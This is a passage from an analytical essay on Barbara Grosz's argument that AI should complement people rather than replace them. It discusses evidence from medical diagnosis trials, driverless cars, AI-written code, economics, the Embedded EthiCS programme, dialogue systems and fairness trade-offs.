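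The best support for the idea that people and AI have different strengths comes from a simulation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and five AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups of models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians, but groups that included both people and models were the most accurate, because people often knew the answer when the AI failed. The people and models had made their diagnoses separately, so nobody could be talked out of a correct answer, but they can lose these useful differences when they confer.

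Helping clinicians treat real patients is a more demanding test for AI. At one company's clinics in Kenya, an AI tool checks the notes of clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. In an earlier study at the company's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

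Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Treatment nevertheless failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent.

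Grosz's own reply to results like these is that patients need more than a diagnosis from data. Written cases cannot test that, because someone has already listened to the patient and decided what to write down. She could also reply, although she has not done so about these studies, that most of them did not test collaboration in her sense, where partners agree on a recipe and divide the parts between them. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of their experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and the average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. So the evidence counts against having a weaker judge review a stronger one, but it barely tests a real division of labour.

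### Cars and code

Driving is a hard case for Grosz's view because the machine can do the whole job. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

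The freeway incidents are what Grosz's premise about unforeseen conditions would lead us to expect. But human drivers also meet conditions they did not foresee, and they crash more often. The premise is a reason to have someone to call on when a car cannot handle a situation, and to let authorities take the car off a road, but not to put a driver back in every car. Her premise about knowing people in depth is not a reason to do that either, since most passengers do not need the driver to know them, although a frail passenger may need help to the door.

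Grosz makes a more modest claim about cars in the undated video *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*. Unless engineers clear the roads of pedestrians, bicycles and human drivers, even fully autonomous vehicles will have to deal with people, so designers should plan for that from the start. Semi-autonomous cars must also return control to the driver in a way that suits human attention. This is good advice, but a company can follow it and still employ no drivers, so on the present evidence her argument does not show that replacing drivers is a mistake.

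Software is harder to classify. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Claude does most of the coding but people keep their role, so by Grosz's standard it complements them. But the daily amount of code per engineer was also more than 45 times the 2024 amount. Unless the company wants 45 times as much code, it could manage with fewer engineers. Nobody can read that much more code with the same care. A reviewer who approves whatever looks well supported is like the physicians who gave up correct answers.

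### The economic argument

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson reached a conclusion similar to Grosz's, but his argument rests on economics rather than on what patients or pupils need. Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022) describes his paper "The Turing Trap", whose title refers to the ambition to make machines that imitate people. He argues that machines can automate only some of the tasks people already do, whereas people with machines could do far more, including many new things. Most of the rise in living standards has come from new products and abilities rather than from making existing products more cheaply. Replacing workers can cut a company's costs, but he thinks there is more to gain from extending what people can do. The trap is an economy in which AI makes a few people prosperous and leaves everyone else without power.

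Brynjolfsson does not expect the market to avoid this by itself. His Stanford colleague Michael Spence points out that tax policy favours companies that install machines over those that hire people, and suggests shifting it. Grosz agreed with Ford that the pressure to cut costs is part of capitalism, but she looked first to engineers and companies for a solution. She said Volvo had made safety a competitive advantage, and companies could do the same with systems that work well with people. The comparison is a little optimistic, because car buyers pay for their own safety, while callers stuck with a bad automated menu have usually already bought the product.

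The economic argument also has a gap, because it depends on the new tasks needing people. That was a safe assumption in 2022, but an AI that can do most existing mental work may be able to do much of the new work too. Grosz's claim that patients and pupils need someone who knows them does not depend on that assumption, but it applies to far fewer jobs.

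## What she asks of designers, from talking dolls to large language models

Grosz looks to engineers first because she thinks their design choices partly determine a system's effect on society. In Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence*, she used customer service as an example and said companies could have let customers talk first to a person assisted by a computer. The person would get to know the customer and catch the computer's misunderstandings, and the computer would help the person answer faster. This design complements the employee instead of replacing them as the usual chatbot does, though both could use the same language technology.

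Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) argue more generally in *Embedded EthiCS* that nobody can regard computing technologies as "value-neutral". They point to facial recognition software that discriminates against people of colour and self-driving cars that cannot cope with jaywalkers. They say developers should look for such harms before anyone suffers them. They admit that there is no simple method for this, because designers often have to trade one value against another.

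The demand is in tension with Grosz's own premise that every system will encounter conditions its makers did not foresee. If that is true, designers will also miss some of the harms. Her claim is more convincing if it is about choices that are hard to reverse, such as what information a system collects and what it encourages people to do.

### A doll that invites confidences

Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel sold for young children, involved both kinds of choice. As Grosz explained in her lecture at the University of Georgia, a child pressed a button to talk to it. The doll filled in blanks in its scripts from what the child said, and adapted its replies as it collected information about the child's likes and dislikes. To do this, the company recorded the child's sentences and analysed them in the cloud. Grosz asked whether it was ethical to encourage a child to confide in a computer system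 and trust its advice.

In the slides for her 2023 Stanford keynote, *Embedded EthiCS*, she reproduced a conversation with the doll from a 2015 issue of *The New York Times Magazine*. The doll asks what nice things the child's sister does for her, and the child says there are none. The doll then asks about the last nice thing her sister did, and the child says her sister helped with a project and then destroyed it. "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" the doll answers. Later it suggests telling the sister how cool she is. The child says her sister is not cool, and the doll replies that her sister might appreciate hearing it.

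The doll follows a script about being nice to siblings while the child describes a grievance. The exchange is funny, but the doll would probably have replied just as cheerfully if the child had said that someone was hurting her. A modern language model would be much more likely to detect this. That would fix the blunder but not answer Grosz's question, because a child has more reason to confide in a doll that understands her, and her words still go to a company.

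### The money team

Grosz's other example comes from a course on the design and ethics of intelligent systems that she began teaching in 2015. She asked students to imagine working on a social media company's "money team", her name for the group responsible for advertising revenue. The team had just signed a major client with a new fitness product. The students had to compare two ways of making recommendations, one based on similarities between users and the other on similarities between items. They also had to list five features of a user's profile or data that could help decide who would see the advertisement, and where.

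These instructions don't mention ethics, but the last task raises many ethical questions. The people most likely to respond to a fitness advertisement may be those unhappy with their bodies, and their posts and photographs may reveal who they are.

Harvard Gazette's *Trailblazing initiative marries ethics, tech* (2020) describes a version in which the client was a clothing maker. Two days earlier, the class had discussed an experiment in which Facebook secretly altered users' news feeds to see the effect on their emotions, and the students were outraged. But when they had to decide what information to collect about their own customers, not one group discussed the ethical implications. The next time Grosz taught the course, one student said she had thought about the ethics, but "it didn't seem relevant".

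Grosz concluded that even people who care about ethics forget it when they are absorbed in a technical problem. She also concluded that designers should decide what they ought to know about people before they collect data, "not collect everything and then say 'Oh, I shouldn't have this information'".

This is anecdotal evidence from a classroom. The students may have kept quiet about ethics because the exercise didn't mention it, and they might have behaved differently with real customers. But an employer's instructions often don't mention it either, so the exercise was realistic in the most important respect.

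### Teaching designers to notice

A separate ethics course is a poor remedy for forgetting about ethics, because students can forget it as soon as they return to their technical work. In 2017 Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme that puts ethics into ordinary computer science courses. A philosopher and the course's lecturer choose an ethical problem raised by the technical material, then prepare one or two class sessions and an assignment on it. In a course on designing interactive systems, for example, students imagine being developers who must decide whether to make their company's website usable by disabled people, even if they have to do the work in their own time.

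The programme grew from four courses in spring 2017 to 47 by spring 2023, when it had reached 9,500 students. Grosz and colleagues published survey results for nine of the early courses. At least 80 per cent of respondents in each course found the session interesting, but the share who said it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. These results don't show whether the sessions change what graduates build. Grosz and her colleagues hypothesise that repeated exposure will make ethical thinking a habit, but in 2020 the programme's co-director Jeffrey Behrends told the Harvard Gazette that measuring the effect was a "very difficult evaluation problem".

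Some students were unimpressed. Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that about 50 people came to a session for a course of nearly 200. One student told her that the right answer was usually obvious in advance, though others enjoyed the sessions. Lattman had a more serious complaint about the lecturer's question of what software engineers should do if they could foresee that a design would cause harm. She wrote that she wouldn't make that design choice, as any decent person would say, but she still had no idea what to do if a manager at a well-paid job told her to make it.

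### Employers and markets

Lattman's complaint points to a weakness in any appeal to designers. They answer to employers, who answer to markets. A money team that refuses to use revealing data may lose the client to a competitor. Grosz first replies that training gives graduates the skill and confidence to tell colleagues that something is wrong and explain why. But she told the Harvard Gazette that the industry also needs different incentives, without which "it's quite hard to change Silicon Valley practice".

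She had said much the same to BASF, that managing the risks of AI takes policies and regulation as well as design. She said companies should treat ethical design as seriously as efficient algorithms and share what works. She also wanted technologists, social scientists, cognitive scientists and lawyers to help write regulations. Regulation is a good answer to the problem of competition, because a rule about what data advertisers may use binds every company at once. But if incentives matter so much that regulation is needed, teaching designers to notice a harm will often do little until somebody changes what their employers gain from it.

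Grosz had a chance to address institutions when she chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022). The National Academies advise the United States government on science, and the National Science Foundation, which funds research, sponsored the study. The committee made eight recommendations to researchers, universities, funders, publishers and professional societies. The first was to consider ethical and social consequences from the start of a project. Several of the others describe how to do this:

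- Projects with social aims should involve the people they will affect from the first design through testing, deployment and redesign.
- Researchers should report the limitations of whatever they release, including possible biases and the risks of using it in other settings.
- Funders should ask applicants to discuss ethics throughout a proposal, because a separate section would treat it as an add-on.
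- Universities should train people who can judge computing systems before a company or public body buys them.

The first of these partly addresses the problem of unforeseen conditions, because designers who keep consulting people after deployment can learn about harms they missed. The last matters most to whether AI replaces people, because employers choose how to use the systems they buy. The committee warned that computing research might become much more responsible while the use of computing continued on its "current problematic trajectory".

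The committee also concluded that governments need to regulate computing to protect people from harm, but its assignment did not include direct recommendations on regulation, so it said little about what the rules should be. It acknowledged that there was "little if any empirical data" on whether its proposals would work.

### What dialogue systems lacked

Grosz applied the demand to her own field in *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, the 2018 lecture article where she also looked back on her early experiments. By then millions of people were talking to phone assistants and customer-service chatbots. She argued that these systems worked best in short exchanges on a narrow subject, whereas real conversations are long and people stray from the subject as their needs change.

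Grosz thought the systems lacked an understanding of how a conversation is organized and what it is for. She borrowed an example from the linguists Livia Polanyi and Remko Scha, in which a speaker says that John left the groceries, breaks off to tell some children to stop what they are doing, and then says "I put them away after he left". The children are the nearest candidates for "them", but a listener knows that the speaker means the groceries, partly because the tone of voice marks the interruption as an aside. A system that first turns speech into plain text loses that clue.

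She thought designers could use SharedPlans to work out what a system must keep track of: why the participants are talking, how they mean to reach their goal and who is doing which part. They could combine this with machine learning, much as other researchers had improved language programs by adding knowledge of grammar. She did not expect every chatbot to contain a full model of its user's plans, because that would need far more knowledge than most systems had.

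The harm comes from what people infer when a machine answers well. Someone who can tell you where the nearest emergency room is can usually also tell you where to get a flu shot or have a sprained ankle treated, so people expect the same of a machine. Grosz's students found assistants that failed on such questions. When asked where to get a sprained ankle treated, one returned web pages about how to treat it. A similar mistake about a heart attack could kill someone.

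Grosz derived from SharedPlans a rule that agents must not commit to doing what they know they cannot do. She said few systems obeyed it. A program with no information about its own abilities can follow this rule and still commit to things it cannot do, so to be useful the rule must also require designers to find out where a system fails and make the system report those limits. In Harvard Magazine, Grosz said that "dumb systems that people think are smart" are a greater danger than clever ones that recognize what they cannot do.

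She was also concerned about whose speech researchers use to train these systems. She told BASF that conversations on Twitter and people's stilted exchanges with phone assistants are unlike ordinary dialogue, so researchers need recordings of real conversations, made with the speakers' permission. These should not come only from college students, heavy users of social media or speakers of English, since dialect and culture affect how people converse even within one country. A system trained on too narrow a group may serve that group well but misunderstand other people.

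Data can also be unrepresentative because it faithfully records prejudice. Harvard Magazine's *Language as a litmus test for AI* explains that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The numbers for "man" and "woman" are related in much the same way as those for "king" and "queen". But the numbers also reflect the associations of a word like "CEO", so a program that uses them can produce biased results that nobody intended.

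### A forecast that chatbots overtook

The same article, from January 2019, reported that Grosz expected systems able to take part in everyday human dialogue "probably decades hence", in the magazine's words. She was open-minded about the method but thought it might have to combine neural networks with models and rules of language written by people.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later. Its successors hold long conversations on almost any subject, and some have passed Turing tests. They easily handle questions like the one about which gas stations are open. Developers built them from neural networks, without programming in anything like focus spaces or SharedPlans. So the forecast of decades was wrong, and the hybrid proved unnecessary. Grosz's belief that systems would need to learn from real dialogue also seems mistaken, because the models learned most of their language from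 written text. Her point about fairness still applies, since that text comes mainly from people who write online.

The theory has held up better than the forecast. It describes what someone in a conversation has to keep track of, and a model might learn to do that from examples. The success of language models shows that engineers did not have to program this ability by hand, but the ability may still be necessary.

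The rule about knowing one's limits has become more important, because people tend to trust fluent systems more than clumsy ones. In the autumn of 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some leading models guess far more often than others on questions they can't answer correctly. This suggests that whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing depends a good deal on how developers train it, as Grosz would expect.

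### What she has said since 2022

Grosz has said little in public about language models. In the slides for her 2023 Stanford keynote, she followed the Hello Barbie conversation with a single line, "And now there's ChatGPT and its siblings." The slide's heading, about dialogue systems going from gaffes to ethical problems, suggests she saw chatbots as part of the same problem.

Her fullest statement is a short contribution to Baltimore, Cerf and colleagues' *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines* (2025), which collects remarks from two meetings. The meetings took place in November 2023 and February 2024 (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, 2025). Grosz credited generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with "stunning successes" in language processing. She described a dialogue with such a system as a guided and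 "sometimes collaborative" search for an answer. But she thought it still lacked features of human conversation. She saw the new job of "prompt engineering" as a sign of this, since people don't need an engineer to phrase their questions to colleagues.

Most of her contribution is about checking the results. She recalled a theoretical physicist who complained that computers had made his students worse at modelling, because they trusted the answers and never developed a feeling for which ones made sense. She wrote that computer scientists are as prone as anyone to assume that a computer's answer is right, and that it is hard to tell whether generated code does what the user intended. She called for research on verifying such code, and the need for it has grown now that AI writes most of the code at some companies. The physicians who gave up correct diagnoses on an AI's advice show that the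 bias toward trusting computers extends well beyond programming.

Grosz and 23 co-authors also wrote *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues), an editorial on the use of AI in research. According to Korsen's *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2024), the editorial sets out five principles of human accountability and calls for a council to give continuing guidance. Because it is a joint statement about science, it offers little evidence of her own view of AI at work.

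Her most recent material, *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education* (Grosz, 2026), is a set of slides for a National Academies event on 30 March 2026. In them, she lists questions that lecturers could raise in computing courses. One is how new technologies can rebuild trust in what people see online now that AI makes fake videos easy to produce. Another is which measure of fairness to favour when the measures conflict.

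An invented example shows how they can. A court uses a program to label defendants as high or low risk. In two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those labelled low risk, so the label means the same thing in both groups. But the groups reoffend at different rates overall:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
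| People labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| People labelled high risk who do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 64% | 10% |

The program treats the groups equally by one measure, but by another it is far harsher on the first group, where most of the people who will not reoffend get the worse label. No program can make the label equally predictive for both groups and also give them equal error rates, unless the groups reoffend equally often or its predictions are perfect. Somebody has to choose which to equalize, and a designer who never considers the question makes that choice unintentionally.

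Grosz's third question is how the choice of a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximize, might disadvantage some groups of people in a ride-hailing app. If the score counted only fares, for instance, the app might learn to send cars to wealthy districts and leave people elsewhere waiting. A score that also penalized long waits would lead the app to distribute the same cars differently.

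Grosz also asks why anyone should learn to program if generative AI can do much of what a computer science degree teaches. The slides contain no answer, and she doesn't say in any of these statements whether language models have changed her view on replacing people. Her earlier remarks do suggest a reason to learn, since students who have never programmed without help may not recognize bad code. That reason holds only while people are better than machines at finding the mistakes.
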